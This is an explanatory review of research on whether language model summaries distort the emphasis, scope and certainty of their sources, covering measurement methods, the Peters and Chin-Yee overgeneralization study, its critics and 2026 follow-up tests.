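# Do Language Model Summaries Distort the Emphasis of Their Sources? The Evidence

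## What it means for a summary to distort emphasis, and how this is measured

A summary distorts emphasis when it gives content a different weight, scope or certainty than the source does, even if every sentence in the summary is true. For example, it might spend most of its length on a minor point, or leave out the condition on which a finding depends. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch either problem, but researchers who check large language models' summaries of news, research papers, meetings and medical records have mostly looked for false statements.

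### How a language model writes a summary

To get a summary from a language model, a user gives it a prompt containing an instruction and the source. The instruction can simply be "summarize this", or it can also set a standard for the summary. For example, Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash three news articles with different stances on abortion and asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

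The prompt and source must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. When a source is too long, part of it must be removed. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, cut each input to fit the window of the model they were testing. A passage that is cut cannot appear in the summary, however important it is.

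The model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs produce almost the same summary. At 0.7 or 1, the summaries differ, so a single summary is one of many the model could have produced. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, note that many chatbot websites do not let users change the temperature.

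Before anyone uses a model, developers put it through preference training, which trains it toward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may mark down answers that hedge, or that are precise but complicated, and that models may therefore learn to write with more confidence than their material allows. They did not test this explanation.

Nothing in this process specifies how much space each part of a source should get, but models still make fairly consistent choices. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words and tracked which questions a reader could still answer as the summaries got shorter. Each model kept largely the same content from run to run, but its choices matched only weakly with what 18 experts rated as important.

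### Faithfulness, coverage and emphasis

Faithfulness is whether the source supports each statement in the summary. Coverage is how much of the source, and which parts of it, the summary draws on. Faithfulness is easier to check, because a checker can search the source for support for each sentence. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no sentence to check. A summary can be accurate throughout and still omit a qualification needed to convey the source's meaning.

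A test of faithfulness can easily end up measuring how much of a summary comes from each document. Wan and colleagues imagine five documents with no overlap and a five-sentence summary that takes one accurate sentence from each. Comparing the whole summary with any one document gives a faithfulness score of only 20%, because the other four sentences come from elsewhere. Comparing each sentence with the document that best supports it correctly shows that the summary is entirely faithful.

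Measuring coverage, unlike measuring faithfulness, requires deciding what belongs in a summary. The evaluation guidelines in *OpeNLGauge* (2025) treat content selection as more subjective than factual consistency for this reason. In medicine, the method in *OmitEHR* (2026) addresses this by separately scoring how likely a clinician would be to include a sentence from the patient's record and whether the new summary contains it. A model estimates that likelihood from past summaries by clinicians. This standard is workable where a profession has produced thousands of examples, but most readers have no comparable examples for most of the summaries they read.

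A summary distorts emphasis when it changes the proportion of space given to each topic in the source. Suppose a report on a new drug has four paragraphs on benefits, four on harms and two on the limits of the evidence. If a model's summary has four sentences on benefits, one on harms and none on the limits, it overemphasizes the benefits even if every sentence is true.

| Topic | Share of source | Share of summary | Gap |
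|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Harms | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Limits | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

The gaps add up to 80 points. This sum counts each shift twice, because every point one topic gains is lost by another, so the distortion is half the sum, or 40 points. Two of the five sentences would have to change topic for the summary to match its source.

A second summary might have two sentences on benefits, two on harms and one on limits. If each sentence draws on one paragraph, both summaries are fully faithful and both cover five paragraphs out of ten. They would get the same faithfulness score and the same total coverage score, even though their emphasis gaps are 40 and 0.

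Statisticians call this measure the total variation distance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, apply the same formula to a model's opinions. The model reads a company's financial disclosure, then a summary of it, and after each assigns probabilities to a bearish, neutral or bullish outlook. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities measures how far the summary shifted the model's judgment.

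This calculation requires a standard of comparison, and the source's own proportions are only one option. The first summary would satisfy a reader who asked about benefits. And if a source gives a fatal side effect a single line, a summary that copied its proportions would serve the reader badly.

### The kinds of distortion

Changes of scope and certainty affect single claims. An overgeneralization is a claim in the summary that is broader than the matching claim in the source. It is often a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" where the source reported what happened to a certain group of patients in a certain trial. A summary makes a claim more certain when it drops a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "the study suggests". Claim smoothing occurs when a summary of several sources states a joint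 conclusion more decisively or broadly than the sources together support. The line between distorted emphasis and unfaithfulness is unclear in these cases, since a strict checker would call the broader claim unsupported and a lenient one would accept it.

Summaries can also omit caveats and other context disproportionately. Lee and colleagues split quarterly company filings into single facts and labeled each as a headline result, context (caveats, comparisons, offsetting signals) or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. The drop was smaller for earnings call transcripts, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit in a summary of the same length.

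Position bias means giving content more or less weight because of where it appears in the input. A primacy effect is a position bias toward content that comes first. A framing change is a difference in tone (positive, neutral or negative) between source and summary. Viewpoint balance is the share of a summary given to each side of a dispute, compared with a stated standard such as each side's share of the source.

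One summary can show several of these at once. If the drug report opens with its four paragraphs on benefits, the lopsided summary could reflect their position, a bias toward good news, or a tendency to rank benefits as most important. Only rearranging the source can separate the effect of position from the other two, so Ma had Gemini summarize each set of three articles in all six possible orders.

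### The measuring tools

The most direct method is hand coding, in which people read the source and the summary and classify the claims in each by written rules. Peters and Chin-Yee had two coders mark whether each text contained a broad conclusion. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from a model, recoded 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Hand coding is slow, and a yes-or-no code cannot distinguish a summary with one broad claim from a summary with five.

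People's verdicts on whole summaries are less reliable than their verdicts on single claims. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined summaries that people had labeled faithful in four widely used test collections. Five language models all flagged at least one sentence as unsupported in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the collection. A human reviewer checked a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed between 50% and 89% as real errors. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right, so it is safer to ask them about one claim at a time.

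Measuring word overlap takes comparatively little effort. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "The drug may reduce deaths" shares four of its five words with "the drug will reduce deaths", which drops the hedge, but only one with "the medicine could save lives", which keeps it. Scores also vary with the type of document. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) found they were about twice as high for government reports as for earnings calls when the summaries were of similar quality.

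Other tools compare meaning using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content end up close together. BERTScore embeds each word and pairs it with its nearest counterpart in the other text. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) embedded whole passages. It divided each source into thirds and counted a summary as showing primacy if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. To measure tone, it used a model that labeled source and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

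Embeddings are poor at detecting small changes that matter a lot. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took 8,327 short texts and made two versions of each: a near-copy with one fact altered (for example, a magnesium surface became beryllium) and a rewrite that kept every fact. A small embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The test was harsh because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, but a summary that deletes one "may" is also a near-copy with a small, important change.

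An entailment test checks whether one text follows from another. SummaC, a common version, uses a trained model to score whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. This suits faithfulness, but it checks only whether the source entails the summary, so it doesn't penalize omissions. In Adeola's example, "a person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "a person is reaching up", even though the second omits the shirt. Likewise, "the drug lowered blood pressure and raised the risk of stroke" entails "the drug lowered blood pressure", so a summary could pass the test while leaving out the stroke risk.

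Karkehabadi and colleagues reversed the entailment test by checking whether the summary supported a given fact from the source. They used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with only one summary in each pair containing the fact. An entailment model scored 0.640 at identifying which summaries contained it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. It scored 0.764 to 0.825, but only 0.591 to 0.624 after they subtracted the effect of rewording alone. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) found the same weakness in six existing faithfulness measures, including SummaC. Rewording a summary without changing its meaning changed their scores, some a little and some a lot.

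Whether an effect appears can depend on the metric. Ma scored the same summaries with BERTScore, ROUGE-L and SummaC. The summaries were closer to whichever article came first when measured by BERTScore, but position made no statistically significant difference to the ROUGE-L or SummaC scores.

The last tool is a second language model instructed to grade the summary. It can follow a paraphrase and costs little, but its grades tend to cluster near the top of the scale. When Fahimi and colleagues had a model grade five systems on three public document collections, every average for freedom from fabrication was at least 9.97 out of 10. When the systems had to summarize several related documents in 100 words, that grade fell by about five points on average. Fahimi and colleagues attributed the drop to the judge treating omitted details as fabricated ones. A judge with that fault is a poor guide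 to emphasis, which depends on what a summary leaves out.

One proposed method is to list the source's facts, tag each as a main point or a supporting detail, and multiply the share of main points that a summary keeps by the share of supporting details that it leaves out. A summary with 8 of 10 main points and 5 of 20 details would score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. This comes closer to measuring emphasis than any of the measures above, though a model still decides which points are the main ones.

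Language models that judge summaries can be biased. Wan and colleagues found that reordering the source documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy in judging faithfulness by up to 7.8 points. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small and mid-sized models to choose between a person's summary and a model's summary of similar length, and the models rarely chose the person's. Careful study design may correct for such biases. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) took steps against judge bias and found that human summaries did better than model summaries on informativeness and faithfulness.

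### Reading an odds ratio

Studies of overgeneralization often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose 20% of human summaries and 50% of model summaries contain an overbroad claim. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the humans and 50 to 50, or 1, for the models. The odds ratio is therefore 4, although the models' rate is only 2.5 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates when the outcome is rare (a rise from 1% to 4% has an odds ratio of 4.1), but the two differ more when the outcome is common.

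Peters and Chin-Yee describe an odds ratio of 4.85 between model and human summaries as "nearly five times more likely". This is true of the odds, but the difference in rates can be much smaller. If half of the human summaries had contained a broad claim, the same odds ratio would mean that 83% of the model summaries did, about 1.7 times the human rate.

### Two views

One view, represented by Peters and Chin-Yee, is that language models overstate and skew their sources in consistent ways. Grawitch takes the opposing view in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing against their study that much of what researchers have measured happens in any summary, because readers expect a summary to interpret as well as shorten. The two sides disagree about whether current systems still overstate, whether a passage's position determines how much weight it gets, whether summaries shift tone and the balance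 between viewpoints, and whether readers draw the wrong conclusions. They also disagree about which distortions result from a particular prompt or ordering and which would recur whatever the user did.

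## The case that language models overgeneralize research findings

Most of the evidence for this view comes from one experiment. Peters and Chin-Yee had ten language models write 4,900 summaries of scientific papers and compared the conclusions with those in the originals. Overall, the models' summaries stated broader conclusions than the papers did. Experts who summarized some of the same papers did not broaden the conclusions by a statistically significant amount.

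Researchers may limit a conclusion to certain patients, doses or periods because their evidence goes no further. A summary that omits those limits makes a claim the study didn't test, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. A doctor who relies on it could prescribe a treatment to patients it doesn't suit. The experts' summaries were also short but mostly kept the limits, which suggests that the omission is avoidable.

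### Earlier findings on medical evidence

Researchers had seen models overgeneralize before anyone measured how often. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and an early version of ChatGPT summarize 53 Cochrane Reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question. Specialists checked each four-sentence summary against the review's abstract.

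The specialists found few invented facts, but some summaries changed the scope or certainty of a finding. One left out the subtype of dementia that a review had covered, so the review's conclusion seemed to apply to dementia in general. Some summaries overstated certainty and others understated it. One review reported moderate-certainty evidence that a procedure inside the blood vessels raised the short-term risk of stroke and death, but the summary conveyed low confidence in that evidence. These examples show that models can distort scope and certainty, but not that they tend to overstate findings.

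### How the experiment worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected the 25 most recent research abstracts, counting back from December 2023, from each of eight journals. Of the 200 abstracts, 100 came from four general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and 100 from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature* and *Science*.

They also took 100 full-length clinical studies from the medical journals. Each had a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists summarize new research for an expert audience. This let the researchers directly compare human and model summaries of the same articles.

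The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2, which were in wide use when the study began in January 2024. In March 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They used three prompts. In the plain prompt, they only asked for a summary. In the step-by-step prompt, they told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, wording that had improved accuracy in earlier research. In the accuracy prompt, they told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

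Coders then looked for three features in the claims each text made about its results:

- **A generic.** In one abstract, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations.
- **The present tense.** A past-tense result describes the people in the study, while a present-tense one extends to people now. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, which became "does not significantly increase" in ChatGPT-3.5's summary.
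- **A recommendation.** The text tells people what to do. One abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

Peters and Chin-Yee classified a text's conclusion as "generalized" if the text had at least one of these features and "restricted" otherwise. They judged summaries against their sources, a standard that critics dispute, and did not assess whether the broader claims were true. Generics are a problem under this standard because they don't specify how many members of the category they cover. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently.

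The yes-or-no code mostly records verb tense. For the four older models, under every prompt, exactly as many summaries went from restricted to generalized as moved from past to present tense. This is partly true by definition, since generics must be in the present tense. But the result doesn't depend on tense alone. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 of its 200 summaries and removed them in 17. However, the four models dropped recommendations more often than they added them, in 30 of 800 summaries versus 19.

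### The dulaglutide sentence

Dulaglutide is a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the concluding sentence of a report on a trial of the drug in young people with a sentence from LLaMA 3.3's summary. The summary sentence describes dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group.

| | Trial's conclusion | LLaMA 3.3's sentence |
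|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Absent |
| Comparison | Superior to placebo | "Effective" |
| Duration | Through 26 weeks | Absent |
| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Body-mass index | No effect | Absent |
| Tense | "Was" | "Is" |
| Safety | Absent | "Safe" |

Omitting the comparison with placebo is more serious than omitting the detail about metformin and insulin, which excludes few patients. The trial shows that dulaglutide works better than a placebo, but not whether it works as well as other treatments. A reader told only that it is "effective" could easily take that as a reason to choose it over an alternative.

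The 26 weeks matter because type 2 diabetes usually lasts for many years. The missing result on body-mass index also matters, because related drugs are known for causing weight loss in adults, so a reader might expect the same here.

The word "safe" adds a claim that is not in the trial's concluding sentence, though the data give it some support. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of these drugs in young people, reports that 69% of participants on placebo had an adverse event, compared with 75% on the lower dose and 73% on the higher one. Nausea, vomiting and diarrhea were more common with the drug, though mostly mild and short-lived. But the trial's 154 participants were too few to reveal a rare harm.

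The trial's own conclusion refers to youths with type 2 diabetes, but the trial admitted only those with a body-mass index above the 85th percentile. A summary can therefore match its source and still overgeneralize the findings.

Some of the other coded changes are much smaller. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is" but kept the comparison group and the restriction to adults with obesity. The coding counts this change the same as the one in the dulaglutide sentence.

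### Models compared with experts

The comparison with experts' summaries from NEJM Journal Watch is the strongest part of the case. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in the articles themselves (95% CI 4.22 to 10.71), and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

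These figures pool 600 summaries, 400 from GPT-4 Turbo, either directly or through the ChatGPT website, and 200 from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds ratio compared with the experts varied widely between models. It was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The result for GPT-4 Turbo accessed directly was not significant at the study's threshold, which was stricter than usual because the researchers ran several analyses. Three rounds with the ChatGPT-4 website on the same articles gave odds ratios of 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5.

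Peters and Chin-Yee did not test Claude or LLaMA on full articles. They also point out that specialists writing for other specialists may be unusually careful, and that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate. So although the models did worse than these specialists, the study doesn't show how they compare with science writers in general.

Coverage of the study also broadened its conclusions. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, described the result as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the increase for one model, LLaMA 3.3, with one prompt on medical abstracts, and it measures broader conclusions, not inaccurate ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the fivefold difference between models and experts to Llama and to all 4,900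 summaries, but that comparison covered 600 summaries, none of them by a Llama model.

### The spread between models

All ten models summarized the medical abstracts, and six did so with all three prompts. Twenty of the 100 original abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
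| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

LLaMA 3.3 did worst. Peters and Chin-Yee describe its summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 abstracts and, with the plain prompt, in 89 of 100 summaries, about four and a half times as many. The odds rose from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 8.1 (89 to 11), a raw odds ratio of about 32. The published figure is higher because it comes from a regression that also accounts for the prompt and for differences between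 abstracts.

The study lists six models' summaries as significantly broader than the abstracts and four models' summaries, including those of all three Claude models, as not significantly different. ChatGPT-4.5, listed as significantly broader, produced 41 generalized summaries (p = 0.047), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, listed as not significantly different, produced 40 (p = 0.064). Neither result meets the corrected threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set. By that rule, five models were significantly broader.

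Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science, and Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker because it doubled the number of generalized conclusions with the plain prompt, though the increase was not statistically significant.

### Nearly all of the rise is in medical abstracts

The published counts cover all 200 abstracts and, separately, the 100 medical ones. Subtracting one from the other gives the result for the multidisciplinary abstracts, which only the four older models summarized. These are the numbers with the plain prompt:

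| Text | Generalized, of 100 medical | Generalized, of 100 multidisciplinary |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 91 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | 83 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | 86 |

GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the 200 abstracts contained 33 more generalized conclusions than the abstracts themselves, and 30 of those were in medicine. GPT-3.5's summaries contained 14 more, all in medicine. LLaMA 2's summaries of the multidisciplinary abstracts contained fewer generalized conclusions than the originals.

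One reason is that medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results, as Peters and Chin-Yee note. The abstracts in *Nature* and *Science* mostly counted as generalized already, so a model could hardly add to the total. Only 12 multidisciplinary abstracts had a restricted conclusion, compared with 80 medical ones.

The two groups look more alike when their increases are measured against that room to rise. GPT-4 Turbo's net increase was 3 out of a possible 12 in the multidisciplinary group (25%) and 30 out of 80 in the medical group (38%). With the accuracy prompt, the increases were 7 out of 12 (58%) and 36 out of 80 (45%). Twelve abstracts are too few to establish a rate, so these figures can't show that summaries in other fields avoid overgeneralization. The study's evidence is almost entirely about clinical research. Its highest rates come from medical abstracts, and all 100 full-length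 articles were medical too.

### Whether newer models are worse

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. The newer models summarized only medical abstracts, so a fair comparison has to leave out the multidisciplinary ones. With the plain prompt, the four older models generalized more often than the original medical abstracts by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the six newer models by 32. Much of that difference comes from LLaMA 3.3, without which the newer models' average is 24.6.

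Within each company's models, newer ones mostly overgeneralized more. Claude 2 was 1 point below the abstracts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 11 points above them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20 points above. LLaMA rose from 31 points to 69. OpenAI's models rose from 14 to 30 to 45, then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5, which did better than GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek, at 26 points, also did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

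Most newer models did worse than their predecessors, but the latest OpenAI model in the study did not. Peters and Chin-Yee also accessed the older and newer models differently. They tested the older models through direct access at a temperature of 0.7, and most of the newer ones through chatbot websites, whose settings the companies don't fully disclose.

The newest of the ten models date from early 2025, and developers have since released several generations of successors. The upward trend in this study does not indicate whether those successors are better or worse.

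### Prompts and temperature

Overall, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion to 1.9 times those under the plain prompt, with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26. Peters, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, said the findings "prove the opposite" of the expectation that such a request produces a more reliable summary.

The effect varied too much between models for such a general statement. For the six models that summarized the medical abstracts with every prompt, generalized summaries rose from 315 of 600 to 386. DeepSeek accounts for 41 of the additional 71. Among the other five models, the share of summaries that generalized rose from 54% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 generalized summaries to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee also tried only one wording, a general ban on inaccuracies. They did not test a prompt that asked for what their coders checked, such as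 the past tense or the limits on who was studied.

The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference on average, but it had large, opposite effects on some models. It lowered LLaMA 3.3's count from 89 to 76 and raised DeepSeek's from 46 to 68.

Temperature had a larger effect. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 abstract summaries at temperature 0, and the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. They give no counts for temperature 0, so the actual drop in the rate is unclear, but if a model generalized in half of its summaries at 0.7, that reduction in odds would lower the rate to about 19%. They recommend temperature 0 for important work. Results from the chatbot websites did not differ significantly from those at 0.7, so an ordinary user of those websites would not have had the benefit of the lower setting.

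### Tests on models of 2026

No one appears to have published a direct replication on 2026 models. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test, but it measured certainty, not scope, and most of its tests involved rewriting single sentences rather than summarizing.

Belem and colleagues gave models 397 findings from research papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a new audience, with research findings rewritten as news in the style of *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its source expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. The researchers compared its judgments with those of 129 people. The people agreed with one another only weakly, but the model's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were.

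The results for three of the larger models are below. The shares that became less certain are the total changes minus the increases.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

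All three models overstated radiology findings more often than they understated them. On news, however, GPT-5.4 weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. This is the only one of the table's six comparisons that doesn't fit a general rule that models overstate.

The conventions of news writing might explain some of the changes. Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to human-written news versions of the findings, and it detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models' versions. The comparison is rough because the human writers had more context and different aims.

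Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller models on whole-document tasks, including summarization. Across 500 research abstracts, between 11.3% and 22.7% of the claims that could be matched became more certain, depending on the model. Increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. This is the closest evidence to the original experiment, but the researchers did not validate the matching step against human judgments to the same standard as the sentence test.

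LLaMA 3.3, which appears in both studies, had by far the highest rate of generalized conclusions in the 2025 study. But in the 2026 sentence tests, it strengthened and weakened research findings about equally often, and it weakened radiology findings more often than it strengthened them. A model that broadens claims does not necessarily make them more certain, so a test for one can't replace a test for the other.

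The two studies also disagree about remedies. In the 2026 tests, setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly toward greater certainty. An instruction not to make unsupported statements reduced changes in both directions. With a further instruction to preserve certainty, increases and decreases were roughly equal, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the level of certainty. The different measures and tasks may explain the disagreement, but temperature 0 does not reliably reduce overstatement.

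*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 also often overstated the strength of medical evidence when answering questions. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it stated that there were no randomized trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". This finding comes from reading selected answers, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

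The sources may be changing too. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use. The drop is consistent with authors using models to write or edit, though a comparison of two periods can't establish the cause. If a model removes a hedge while helping to write an abstract, a test that compares the abstract with its summary will not detect the loss.

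## The case that much of this is ordinary summarizing

Grawitch accepts most of what Peters and Chin-Yee measured, but he objects to counting every broader wording as an error. The coders did not ask whether a paper's data justified the broader claim, so a summary could fail their test by stating what a sensible reader would conclude from the paper. In Grawitch's view, the experiment shows how closely models keep to a text, but not whether they distort the evidence.

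Peters and Chin-Yee concede part of this. They write that broad claims are essential to science when the evidence supports them, and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now, not only what happened to the participants. They also note that the models' broader claims often came with hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A hedged claim could still count as generalized under their coding.

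### What readers want from a summary

Grawitch argues that how much a scientific text generalizes depends on its purpose. Authors keep an abstract brief and easy to defend, so they claim little in it. In the discussion section, they interpret the results by connecting them to earlier work, speculating about mechanisms and explaining why a small effect might matter. Grawitch thinks many of the changes that the coders counted as overgeneralizations are milder than what researchers routinely write in discussions. He places summaries between abstracts and discussions, since readers expect a summary to make findings understandable without repeating every caveat, and that takes some generalizing. He adds that Peters and Chin-Yee generalize in their own discussion, where they move from counts of generics and verb tenses to the risks of AI summaries.

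Peters and Chin-Yee answer that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for wider claims. They assume that a summary should keep the scope of its source, which is the point in dispute. Their answer is stronger when the user has also told the model to avoid inaccuracies, and the models mostly broadened conclusions under that instruction too.

Even readers who want interpretation may not want interpretation that the source doesn't support. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested models on journalism tasks and found that they rarely invented facts. Most of their errors were additions of authoritative-sounding analysis that had no basis in the documents. A reporter who has to trace every claim to a document can't use such additions.

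The 2025 study compared summaries with full articles as well as abstracts, and the full articles include the discussion sections that Grawitch has in mind. Models broadened the articles' conclusions, while the specialists who summarized the same articles for NEJM Journal Watch stayed close to their scope. This makes it hard to argue that shortening a paper forces a writer to broaden its claims. Grawitch points out that Journal Watch is a narrow genre, written for clinicians. A good summary for patients or policymakers might go further.

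### The bariatric surgery sentence

One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples fits Grawitch's objection well. DeepSeek's summary of an abstract on bariatric (weight-loss) surgery keeps the patient group and the comparison, still describes an association, and attributes the conclusion to the study. The main difference is that "was" became "is". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change from a non-generic claim to a generic one, but a doctor would probably treat a patient the same way after reading either version.

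Other examples from the same list are harder to defend.

| Subject and model | Abstract | Summary | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery and cancer (DeepSeek) | Surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers | Surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers | Tense |
| Type 2 diabetes after gestational diabetes (ChatGPT-4o) | Each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk | Each additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | An association becomes a cause |
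| A procedure for severely reduced blood flow to a limb (DeepSeek) | "Was safe and could be performed successfully" | "A safe and effective treatment option" | Technical success becomes effectiveness |

Peters and Chin-Yee list the diabetes pair as a change of tense, but the change from "associated with" to "lowers" matters far more. Women with healthier habits may also differ from other women in other ways that reduce their risk, and the abstract's wording allows for that. The coding overstates the problem in the surgery pair and understates it in the diabetes pair. Grawitch is right that the coding cannot separate harmless changes from serious ones, but some of the changes it identified were serious.

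The study's counts also allow a rough test of whether the models were only rewording, in which case they would narrow general conclusions at about the same rate as they broadened restricted ones. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 medical abstracts that had a restricted conclusion (60%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 that had a general one (15%). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 14 of 80 (18%) and 3 of 20 (15%). Although 20 abstracts with general conclusions is a small sample, on these numbers ordinary rewording could account for Claude's changes but not ChatGPT-4o's.

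### How cautious the sources are

Grawitch treats the abstract as the most conservative part of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, came close to testing this. He gave articles from eight journals published by MDPI to GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model. The model named each article's main result and then rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,100 articles received all three ratings. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six journals. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, the three sections had similar ratings.

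If these ratings are right, a summary that matched the confidence of an abstract would often be more confident than the paper's discussion, and comparing the summary with the abstract would not reveal this. The ratings don't refute Grawitch, however, because Thelwall measured how strongly authors state one result, not how widely they generalize from it. Authors can use a discussion both to admit the weaknesses of their main finding and to speculate about what it might mean elsewhere.

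The ratings come from a single model and a single publisher, and no person checked them. Thelwall considers a human check unnecessary because he wanted to know how a model would read each section. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the study doesn't show how confident the sections would seem to a human reader.

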